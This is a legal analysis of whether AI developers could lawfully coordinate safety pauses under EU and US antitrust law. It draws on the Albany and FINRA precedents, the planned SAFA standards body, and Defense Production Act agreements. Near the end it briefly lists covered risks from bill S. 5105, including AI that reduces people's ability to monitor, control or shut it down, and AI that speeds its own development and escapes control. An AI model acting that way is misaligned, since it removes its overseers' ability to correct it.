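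Albany proposed a milder solution, in which the state would set minimum standards and let employers choose their provider. The Court left each member state to decide whether to adopt such a system.

Albany also objected that the fund decided which companies could leave it for insurers that it competed with. The Court had previously ruled that a telephone company could not set the technical standards for equipment that it sold in competition with others. But the Court accepted the pension fund's role because fixed rules determined when the fund had to grant an exemption, and because judging other requests required complex financial estimates. It added that national courts must be able to check that a refusal was not arbitrary or discriminatory. If leading AI developers could decide which smaller rivals a safety agreement exempts, those rivals would need at least the same court review.

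### Jacobs's narrower exemption

Jacobs also thought the Dutch system complied with the cartel ban, but he would have granted a narrower exemption. He presumed that companies making agreements normally act in their own interest, not the public's. He thought collective bargaining deserved different treatment because the treaty encouraged it and because the two sides have opposing interests, which helps to produce a balanced result. He thought ordinary wage agreements do little harm to customers, because wages are only one of a company's costs and employers can still compete by making their workers more productive.

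Jacobs proposed three conditions:

1. Employers and workers must reach the agreement through formal collective bargaining. Employers who coordinate among themselves get no protection.
2. They must act in good faith, so they cannot use an agreement on working hours, for example, as cover for restricting competition in what they sell.
3. The agreement must deal with core subjects such as pay and working conditions, and must not directly affect outsiders such as customers, suppliers or competing employers.

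Applying these conditions, he split the pension deal into three agreements. In his view, the one on how much employers would contribute was exempt, but the agreements to run a single fund and to ask the minister to make it compulsory were not, because they affected insurers and employers who had taken no part in the bargaining.

He still considered both the agreement and the request to the minister lawful. Running a fund together saved employers money and had little to do with the products they sold, and nothing suggested that the original agreement stopped anyone from leaving. On the request, he wrote that companies in a democracy may jointly ask for a law, and that the state alone is responsible for what it decides. This reasoning resembles the American doctrine that protects lobbying, but it is harder to reconcile with the cognac ruling, where the court had counted the traders' request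 for an extension against them.

The Court did not have to settle that point, because it exempted the whole pension agreement. It also did not adopt Jacobs's rule about outsiders, which could have endangered many ordinary collective agreements. In *Protecting collective agreements*, the trade union law firm Thompsons Solicitors criticised him for treating these agreements as mere contracts with limited immunity. Jacobs had also denied that EU law recognised a fundamental right to bargain collectively. That view is now out of date, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, includes that right.

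### Who can use the exemption?

The Court has given employers and unions wide latitude in how they organise a scheme. In *van der Woude* (2000), a Dutch employee wanted his employer's health insurance contribution paid towards a policy of his own choice, but the collective agreement reserved it for a particular insurance scheme. The Court applied the exemption even though an outside insurer provided the cover. In *AG2R* (2011), a French bakery refused to join its industry's compulsory health scheme because it already had insurance. The Court held that the government could extend the scheme to the whole industry even though companies that were already insured could not opt out.

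The Court has been much stricter about who does the bargaining. *Pavlov* (2000) concerned self-employed Dutch medical specialists, whose professional body had set up a pension fund and asked the minister to make it compulsory. The scheme closely resembled Albany's, but the doctors were businesses and were not bargaining with an employer. The Court refused to exempt their agreement because the treaty had no provisions encouraging independent professionals to make collective agreements.

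The Court still upheld the doctors' pension scheme. It found that pension costs had only a marginal and indirect effect on the price of the doctors' services, so the scheme did not appreciably restrict competition. Because the agreement was lawful, the minister could extend it, as in the textile case.

*FNV Kunsten Informatie en Media v Staat der Nederlanden* (2014) concerned musicians who stood in for members of Dutch orchestras. A union had negotiated minimum fees for self-employed substitutes, set at 16% above the pay of employed ones. Advocate General Wahl (2014) described the exemption as well established for agreements between employers and employees, but this agreement also covered people who were formally neither employers nor employees. The Court held that a union acting for self-employed people is an association of businesses and gets no exemption, unless those people are "false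 self-employed", meaning that their situation is comparable to that of employees. A Dutch appeals court later decided that the substitutes were false self-employed.

The European Commission's guidelines of September 2022 turned this idea into practical tests for self-employed people without employees. In the Commission's view, these workers' collective agreements fall outside Article 101 if the workers earn at least half of their work income from one customer, work side by side with employees, or work through a digital labour platform. European ride-hailing drivers may therefore be able to bargain collectively without the state supervision that American drivers need. The Commission also promised not to act against agreements by some other solo workers, such as those negotiating with a company that has ten or more staff or a turnover above €2 million. This promise binds only the Commission,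 so national courts could still rule against those agreements.

An agreement can also fall outside the exemption because of its subject. *Holship* (2016) was decided by the EFTA Court, which interprets similar rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A collective agreement at the Norwegian port of Drammen gave registered dockworkers priority in unloading ships. When the company Holship wanted to use its own employees, the dockworkers' union threatened a boycott. The court held that the priority rule went beyond improving working conditions, because it protected one group of workers at the expense of others and kept competitors out of the market. Jacobs's condition about outsiders would have led to a similar result.

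Recent rulings have not changed the test. In November 2025 the Court upheld most of the EU's minimum wage directive, including its provisions on collective bargaining, according to EU Reporter's *Commission welcomes the judgment of the EU Court largely confirming the validity* (2025). The ruling confirms that EU law still favours collective bargaining but gives companies no new right to negotiate with one another.

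### Rules that serve a public aim

The exception from *Wouters* (2002), for restrictions that serve a legitimate aim, does not require a union. The Dutch bar association had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the ban limited production and technical development, because a combined firm could have offered clients new services. It still upheld the ban, finding that the association could reasonably believe lawyers needed it to stay independent and keep clients' secrets, since Dutch accountants had no comparable duty of secrecy.

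*Meca-Medina* (2006) is closer to an AI safety test. Two long-distance swimmers who were suspended after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone argued that the anti-doping rules restricted competition between athletes. The Court reviewed the permitted level of nandrolone and the penalties, and held that the swimmers had not shown either to be excessive. If AI developers agreed to withhold a model that fails a test, a court would, by analogy, ask whether the threshold was too strict and the delay too long.

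This comparison has become much less useful to them since the sports rulings of December 2023, which took restrictions "by object" out of the exception. An authority does not have to prove the effects of such restrictions, because they are harmful by nature. According to *Moving the goalposts*, an analysis by the law firm Ashurst, Article 101(3) is now the only way to justify these restrictions.

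The CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026) explains how courts should decide whether an agreement belongs to this group. When the pandemic interrupted the 2019/20 Portuguese football season, the league and the players' union agreed to extend players' contracts until the season ended. Separately, the clubs agreed not to hire any player who had terminated his contract because of the pandemic. The competition authority fined the league and the clubs about €11.3 million for the second agreement, which the union had not negotiated.

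The Court held that such a promise normally restricts competition by object, and that an emergency does not in itself create an exception. But it told the Portuguese judges to consider the circumstances. If players could move freely before the remaining matches, rich clubs might strengthen their own teams and weaken their opponents'. The promise therefore restricted competition for players but protected competition on the pitch. The Court distinguished this from an agreement whose other aims are legitimate but unrelated to competition.

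This distinction makes a coordinated pause harder to defend. Preventing a catastrophe is a worthy aim, but it does not make AI developers compete better. Unlike football clubs, which need one another to stage a match, an AI developer can sell its model without any rivals. The Court also counts limits on production capacity among the most harmful kinds of cartel, and lets judges keep their analysis of the context to a minimum in such cases. A pause might therefore be illegal by object even during a real emergency.

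If the Portuguese judges decide that the clubs' promise was not a restriction by object, they can consider the public-interest exception. The CJEU's *Competition* (2026), a press release on the case, confirms that keeping sporting competitions regular is a legitimate aim, but the judges must examine whether the promise was suitable, necessary and proportionate. Ashurst reports that the advocate general was sympathetic, partly because players could still join foreign clubs immediately and Portuguese ones after the season. If every frontier developer paused, buyers of AI would have fewer alternatives than those players had.

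The exception can still protect milder rules. In July 2026 the Court held that it can cover the German football association's rules on players' agents, even though the agents are not members of the association. The Court soon applied the same reasoning to the rules of FIFA, football's world governing body, according to Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem*. An association of AI developers might use the exception to defend a rule requiring its members to use only accredited safety auditors, even though the rule would also affect auditors outside the association. The association would have to show that accreditation made the tests more reliable and did not exclude competent auditors.

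Another case may clarify how much an emergency can excuse. The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania has asked the Court of Justice about basketball clubs that cut their season short in March 2020. According to Lithuania's competition authority, the clubs agreed not to pay players for the rest of the season.

### Could the Albany exemption cover AI safety?

The treaty contained no exception for collective agreements, so the Court inferred one from the treaty's social aims. The best argument for extending this exemption is that the treaty also requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies. If competition law stopped developers from preventing a disaster, it would undermine that aim at least as badly as it would have undermined Dutch pensions.

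Jacobs wrote that unions exist largely to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which workers undercut one another on pay and conditions. AI developers say that competition pushes them to neglect safety in much the same way. EU legislators have also accepted that the industry should help write some of its own rules. The AI Act of 2024 requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage codes of practice for general-purpose models, with developers taking part.

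The best argument against extending the exemption to AI safety agreements is that the treaty supported collective bargaining itself, as well as its goals. No treaty article encourages AI developers to negotiate with one another. The Dutch doctors' claim to the exemption failed because no article encouraged self-employed people to bargain collectively, even though the doctors' pensions had a social purpose. The musicians' claim would have failed for the same reason if they had been genuinely self-employed. The AI Act can't fill this gap, because ordinary legislation does not override the treaty, and encouraging a code on safety practices is very different from authorising companies to limit output.

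Developers negotiating a pause would also have no opposing party like a union. Including customers or safety groups would help, but it would not give the talks a basis in the treaty. Jacobs noted that the Court and the Commission have consistently left product safety to public authorities and the courts, not to private companies.

The argument against seems clearly stronger. A pause would serve a real public purpose, but the Albany exemption required more than that, and a pause would affect customers much more directly than a pension contribution does.

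Developers could perhaps use the exemption by negotiating with their own employees. A union of AI researchers might bargain for protection for members who report dangers, or for the right to refuse work on a model that has failed a safety test. These are plausibly working conditions, so the exemption could cover an industry-wide agreement on them. A promise to delay a release would be much harder to bring under the exemption, because it directly affects customers. If it was the employers who wanted the delay, a court might also doubt that the bargaining was genuine.

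American courts draw a similar line. They exempt some agreements between unions and employers from antitrust law, in addition to the union activity that statutes protect. In *Jewel Tea* (1965), the Supreme Court let a butchers' union and Chicago food shops ban meat sales before 9 a.m. and after 6 p.m., because opening hours were closely connected to the butchers' working hours. But in *Pennington*, decided the same day, it held that a union loses the exemption if it agrees with some employers to impose wages on others. So a union could not safely help the leading AI developers force expensive conditions on start-ups.

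For AI, the doctors' case may be a more useful precedent than Albany. Developers could jointly pay for an independent testing institute while each remained free to decide when to release its models. If the fees were a tiny part of the cost of building a model, and the institute kept each developer's plans secret from the others, the agreement might not appreciably restrict competition. A government could then make membership compulsory without reinforcing a cartel. If the government also gave the institute a monopoly on testing, it would have to justify the monopoly separately, as the Netherlands did for its pension funds.

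## Securities brokers: self-regulation under a federal supervisor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a joint standards body for frontier AI. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The AI body would start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

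### The planned AI standards body

The idea comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a federally overseen body funded mostly by industry. Developers would give the body their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of entering the American market. If the danger grew, its work could include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

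The Trump administration considered putting such a body under the SEC, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Officials drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This account comes from 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

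On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, it would support outside testing of models before release, standardise reports of safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, as a Commerce Department centre already does.

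SAFA had also not settled who could join, though the planners expected the first round to leave out Meta and many open-source developers. It would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has described its enforcement powers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

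Five days after the SAFA report, the three companies signed a separate accord with the White House, along with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. They promised internal controls, outside audits and reviews by a committee of each company's board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

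On 3 December the White House published deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

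The six companies hardly need antitrust immunity to hire auditors, but they would need it to agree to delay a release after a bad audit. The accord would not provide that immunity, just as federal officials' approval did not protect the oil companies in the Socony-Vacuum case.

### How FINRA works

Congress put the stock exchanges under the SEC in 1934. Exchanges had policed their own members for more than a century, and a House committee concluded that "enlightened self-interest" had not been strong enough to stop the abuses that came to light after the crash of 1929. The committee thought business leaders who wanted reform needed the government's help and protection, which is close to what AI executives say now.

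Congress kept self-regulation, however. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". In 1938 Congress extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it took over the policing of member firms from the New York Stock Exchange.

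Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses its business. A new FINRA rule normally goes through these steps:

1. FINRA drafts the rule and files it with the SEC, with an explanation that covers its effect on competition.
2. The SEC publishes the proposal, and anyone can comment.
3. The SEC approves the rule if it fits the securities statutes, and rejects it if it does not. This can take from 45 days to 240 days, depending on whether the SEC opens formal proceedings.
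4. The SEC can later change or delete the rule on its own initiative.

Changes to FINRA's fees and administration can take effect without SEC approval as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. Since 2010, a proposal has also taken effect if the SEC misses its final deadline. The title insurers lost their immunity partly because their fees took effect when state regulators did not object, but the active supervision test in that case applies to supervision by states, not by federal agencies.

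The statute also bars FINRA's rules from fixing commissions or other charges, and from burdening competition more than the statute's purposes require. The law behind the 1933 industry codes had no such ban on price fixing.

When FINRA accuses a broker of breaking a rule, a hearing panel decides the case. The panel usually has a professional hearing officer and two members from the industry. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA and then to the SEC, which looks at the evidence afresh and can cancel or reduce the penalty. After that, the broker can go to a federal appeals court.

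### Where the immunity comes from

No statute expressly exempts FINRA's members from antitrust law, but courts have inferred an exemption, called implied immunity, where an antitrust suit would interfere with the system Congress created.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) shows why self-regulation is not enough. Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas and depended on private telephone lines to members of the exchange for current prices. In 1959 the exchange told its members to cut the lines. It refused to tell him why, and one of his firms soon closed.

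The Court held that the exchange and its members had carried out a group boycott, which would ordinarily be illegal per se. The members had only promised, when they joined, to obey the exchange's directives, and had not discussed Silver with one another. But the Court said that a "blanket subscription to possible future restraints" does not excuse the restraints when they come. An AI developer that joined SAFA and promised to follow its later decisions would be in the same position.

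The exchange argued that federal law required it to police its members' dealings with outsiders. The Court agreed, but set antitrust law aside only as far as necessary to make the securities statute work. At the time, the SEC could not review an exchange's decision in an individual case, so an antitrust suit was the only check on the exchange's treatment of Silver. The exchange could have defended a fair decision, but it could not justify acting against him without notice or a hearing.

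The practice challenged in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) looks much worse from an antitrust point of view. Brokers had fixed their commissions since 1792, when the exchange's founders promised to charge at least a quarter of one per cent. In 1971 an investor sued on behalf of small customers for $1.5 billion in treble damages. The Court unanimously held that the brokers were immune.

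The difference was that the 1934 statute gave the SEC power over commission rates, and the SEC had used it. A study it began in 1958 led the exchange to cut some rates. In 1968 the SEC requested lower charges for large orders, and it ended fixed commissions on 1 May 1975, eight weeks before the ruling. If antitrust courts had condemned all fixed commissions, the SEC's power to decide which ones were reasonable would have been useless. The Department of Justice supported the investor, while the SEC supported the exchanges.

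Justice Potter Stewart, concurring in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, warned that an agency's reserve power over an exchange's rules does not necessarily immunise them. The Court took a broader view of immunity the same day in *United States v. NASD*, by five votes to four. The government had accused mutual funds, brokers and the NASD of preventing a market in which people could trade fund shares below the official price. The SEC could have stopped these restrictions but had accepted them for more than thirty years, which the majority treated as a considered judgment. A state regulator's unused power does not confer immunity, so private companies may get immunity more easily from a federal regulator than from a state one.

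The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007). Investors claimed that leading investment banks had agreed to sell popular new shares only to customers who paid extra, for example by promising to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court dismissed the case after considering four factors, which the law firm Willkie (2007) quotes. In plainer words, they are:

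1. The conduct lies at the centre of what the regulatory statute covers.
2. The agency has clear authority over it.
3. The agency actively and continually regulates it.
4. Applying antitrust law as well would cause a serious conflict.

The fourth factor was the difficult one, because the SEC's rules already prohibited much of what the banks had allegedly done. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that banks need to talk to each other when they sell new shares, and that the SEC draws fine lines between lawful and unlawful talk. Juries around the country might draw those lines differently, and banks would then avoid useful conduct for fear of treble damages. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the securities statutes expressly preserve people's other legal rights.

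Thomas had a good textual argument, and the ruling leaves customers more dependent on the regulator. But Breyer's concern would apply to AI. Suppose a federal agency let developers discuss why a model had failed a test but not when they would release its successor. An antitrust jury would struggle to tell the two conversations apart, especially if engineers had both in the same meeting.

The Congressional Research Service's *"Clear Incompatibility" Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity* explains that government regulation alone does not make an industry immune. In each case the Court looked for a statute and an agency with power over the particular conduct. SAFA would fail at the second factor because no federal agency has authority over its decisions.

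### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

The NASD also ran the Nasdaq stock market, where its supervision failed badly. Dealers there quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer might offer to buy a share at $20 and sell it at $20¼, keeping the difference, called the spread.

In a 1994 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Competing dealers should use odd eighths, such as $20⅛, fairly often, because it lets them beat a rival's price by a small amount. For 70 of the 100 stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never used them. Dealers and traders used the full range of eighths for 100 comparable stocks on the New York and American exchanges.

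If dealers do not quote prices in odd eighths of a dollar, the gap between the best buying and selling prices cannot fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 if dealers quoted prices one eighth apart.

Christie and Schultz had no direct evidence of an agreement, only a pattern that they could not explain by trading volume or other ordinary causes. Other economists, including the Nobel laureate Merton Miller, argued that competitive traders also tend to settle on round prices. That could explain a preference for quarters, but it less easily explains why some dealers suddenly changed their quotes after newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a second paper, Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths on 27 May,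 and that spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half.

The official investigations supported the suspicion. The Department of Justice listened to recordings of traders' phone calls and found that dealers had pressured and harassed others who narrowed their spreads. It sued 24 firms in July 1996 and settled the same day. The firms paid no fine but agreed to record and check a sample of their traders' calls.

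In August the SEC censured the NASD for failing to enforce its rules and properly investigate the dealers' conduct. It found that dealers had too much influence over the association. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. One of its rules had made matters worse by limiting each dealer's spread to 125% of the average of the three narrowest in the same stock. A dealer that narrowed its spread could therefore force its rivals to narrow theirs, which gave them a reason to punish it.

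Private plaintiffs recovered about $1.03 billion in a class action settlement with 37 firms, far more than the roughly $26 million in penalties that 28 firms paid to the SEC in 1999. The dealers' convention had never gone through the SEC's approval process, so the dealers could not say that the agency had chosen it. After *Credit Suisse*, though, defendants in a similar case would argue that the SEC's authority over quotes rules out an antitrust suit, and they might win.

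Critics still accuse FINRA of leniency. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. Kahn cites research by SLCG Economic Consulting, which identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, and its clients may benefit from such criticism, but the Nasdaq affair makes the concern credible.

Although the SEC had full power over the NASD, two professors using a database noticed the problem first. They could do so because outsiders had access to Nasdaq quotes. Independent researchers would have a similar chance with SAFA only if it later published enough about test results, delays and release dates to reveal suspicious patterns.

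### Handing public power to a private body

If Congress gave SAFA a legal monopoly on AI standards, it would also face a constitutional limit, because Congress may not let private companies make binding law for their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers, in agreement with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because those who made the rules could have interests opposed to those of the people bound by them.

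Congress then changed the procedure in a 1937 statute. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers were subordinate to the commission, which made the final decision. FINRA's defenders rely on the same reasoning.

In 2023 FINRA used a fast-track procedure to try to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah firm it accused of breaking an earlier order. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that this was probably unconstitutional, because a private body would have put Alpine out of business without any decision by the government. The court let FINRA's hearing continue but barred it from expelling Alpine immediately. In June 2025 the Supreme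 Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

The ruling would matter if a federally backed AI body paused a release. If the pause lasted 30 days and the government needed 60 days to review it, the pause would end before any official had considered it. A court might treat a temporary delay more leniently than the destruction of a firm, but a careful statute would let the developer ask an official for an urgent decision.

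Congress copied the FINRA model for horse racing in 2020, when it gave a private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under FTC oversight. Kahn reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, but the FTC's role in racing is very similar.

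The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi struck down the racing statute in 2022 because the FTC could check whether the authority's rules were consistent with the statute but could not rewrite the rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite them. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making system but rejected the authority's enforcement powers, because it thought the FTC did not control them closely enough. Two other appeals courts upheld the whole system, partly because the FTC could use its new power to make rules about enforcement.

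In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the appeals courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided the same week. In that case the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company estimates how much money it needs, because the company only advises and a federal agency decides. That reasoning supports a private body that drafts rules for an agency more strongly than it supports one that punishes companies itself.

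### SAFA without a statute

If SAFA launches as The Information described it, it will share FINRA's industry funding and some of its functions, but few of its legal features:

| | FINRA | SAFA without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary |
| New rules | The SEC reviews them and can change them | No agency has to approve them |
| Discipline | The SEC reviews it, then a court | Whatever the members agree to by contract |
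| Protection from antitrust suits | Implied immunity for conduct the SEC regulates | None |
| Risk of an unconstitutional delegation | Real, if FINRA acts without SEC review | None, because it exercises no public power |

The President can use an executive order to have an agency advise SAFA or attend its meetings, but cannot make membership compulsory or create a system of binding rules without authority from Congress. The SEC could not register an association of AI developers under its existing powers, which cover securities.

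SAFA could still standardise incident reports and accredit auditors under ordinary antitrust law. In 2004 Congress extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protected joint research ventures, to standards organisations with open and balanced procedures. The extension protects the organisation but not its participating companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still face treble damages.

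SAFA's founders would have to be careful about whom their standards exclude. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a private association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its safety code. The Supreme Court refused to exempt this from antitrust law as lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. If SAFA's founders wrote a test that open-source models could not pass for reasons unrelated to safety, Meta or Cohere could bring a similar claim.

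Expelling a member would be less risky than Silver's case suggests. In a 1985 case about an office-supply cooperative, the Court held that expulsion without a hearing is illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. SAFA might well meet that condition if large customers or insurers began to insist on its approval. It would then be wise to give developers written reasons and an independent appeal, even though no statute required it.

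The lack of a supervisor matters most for the slowdown that Hassabis described. SAFA's members would be competitors carrying out a joint decision to limit development, and they could not point to an agency that had reviewed it. Any developer that disliked the decision could also leave, since no law would require membership.

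## Defense Production Act agreements and the 2026 AI exemption bill

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body that would have no federal supervisor. The President could provide federal supervision for agreements between competitors under existing law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets rival companies make "voluntary agreements" under close government control, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. S. 5105, a bill that senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would create a special antitrust exemption for AI. It would protect agreements to delay or limit AI development, with much less government control than under section 708.

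### How a section 708 agreement works

An agreement goes through these steps:

1. The President finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. He can then consult companies himself or delegate the job to a senior official, who needs the Attorney General's approval first.
2. Officials and companies write the agreement at meetings that the responsible official chairs. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend. The agency announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, normally lets the public in, and keeps a verbatim transcript.
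3. The responsible official approves the agreement and certifies in writing that it is necessary.
4. The Attorney General consults the FTC and must then find, in writing, that nothing less anticompetitive could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The finding appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
5. While the agreement runs, the companies keep minutes and other records and open them to inspection. The Attorney General and the FTC monitor the agreement, and the Attorney General can change or end it at any time. It expires after five years unless officials repeat steps 3 and 4.

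A company can then use the agreement as a defence in civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws. It has to prove that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. It also fails unless the President or his delegate "actively supervised" the agreement, a condition much like the one the Supreme Court imposes on states.

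### Masks and nuclear fuel

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic. Makers and distributors of medical supplies needed to decide together which hospitals would get scarce masks and gloves. Without antitrust protection, this could have looked like dividing up customers. President Trump delegated the necessary authority in March 2020, FEMA held a public meeting in May, and a five-year agreement took effect on 17 August. The companies still needed a more detailed "plan of action" before they could coordinate supplies. The first plan, for protective equipment, came in December.

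In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Secretary to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies, partly so they could buy enriched uranium together. Without antitrust protection, joint buying by competitors can be illegal for the same reason as joint selling. The Energy Department announced a consortium that August, covering every stage of the fuel supply from mining to reprocessing.

Both agreements were meant to increase supply, whereas a coordinated pause would reduce it. A plaintiff would argue that a pause does not help "provide for the national defense", as the statute requires. The government could reasonably answer that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. An agreement to hold back all models capable of breaking into power stations' control systems until the operators had repaired those systems would fit that definition fairly well.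 An open-ended agreement to slow AI research would fit less easily, and the Attorney General would struggle to justify a finding that nothing less restrictive would work.

The procedure is also slow. Even in an emergency, FEMA took almost nine months to get from the President's delegation to the first plan of action. Developers may release several new models in that time. Officials could shorten the wait by preparing an agreement in advance that specifies the test and the length of the pause.

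### Is the Act still in force?

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which covers voluntary agreements, does not need to be renewed. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that it is one of four sections exempt from the Act's expiry clause. Most of the Act's other powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

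The other powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft of a stopgap funding law included a section to extend them. The stopgap became law in early September and funds the government only until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House bill would renew the powers until 2031. It passed its committee by 41 votes to none in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

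The current administration is willing to use section 708. On 11 June 2026, Trump made the required finding for munitions, citing limited production capacity and fragile supply chains (*Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708*, Federal Register, 2026). He could make a similar finding about AI at any time, but he seems unlikely to, given his objections to the developers' request for a waiver.

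### Why the sponsors want an AI exemption

Schiff, a California Democrat, and Banks, an Indiana Republican, presented S. 5105 mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers collected in bulk from another model. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

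Each American developer sees only the accounts that attack its own models, so sharing information would help all of them, but they are reluctant to do it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He said its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. He also said that American models were now 4 to 6 months ahead of foreign ones, down from 12 to 18 months.

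The article also argues for joint delays. When Anthropic finished Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, it first gave access only to trusted partners. That protects a model from distillation for a while, but if a rival offers an equally good model to everyone, Chinese labs can copy the rival's. So the developers would have to restrict access together, which a court might treat as an output restriction. They might also want to give the government 90 days to examine new models instead of the 30 in a recent executive order, but each might fear losing customers if it did so alone.

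These are good reasons for some kind of protection. The article is not a neutral source, since its writers' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors. Fear of antitrust law may also be an excuse for companies that dislike helping their rivals, and the article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries play a part. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

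### The risks and conduct that S. 5105 covers

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill's text, applies to six risks. In plainer words, they are the potential for AI to:

- be stolen, copied or used by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
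- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The list covers the danger that worried Amodei, that AI speeds up its own development and then escapes control. It leaves out more ordinary harms, such as biased hiring decisions and bad medical advice.

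But the list will not narrow the exemption much for frontier developers, because almost every frontier model would probably qualify. The weapons clause sets no minimum probability, and any model that is very good at finding software flaws has some potential to help build a cyber weapon.

The exemption has two parts. One, the information clause, lets companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance can include software, hardware, data and staff. A company that receives any of this must use it for security, and must have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. For example, if one developer warns another about a method of attack, the recipient should keep the details from its sales team.

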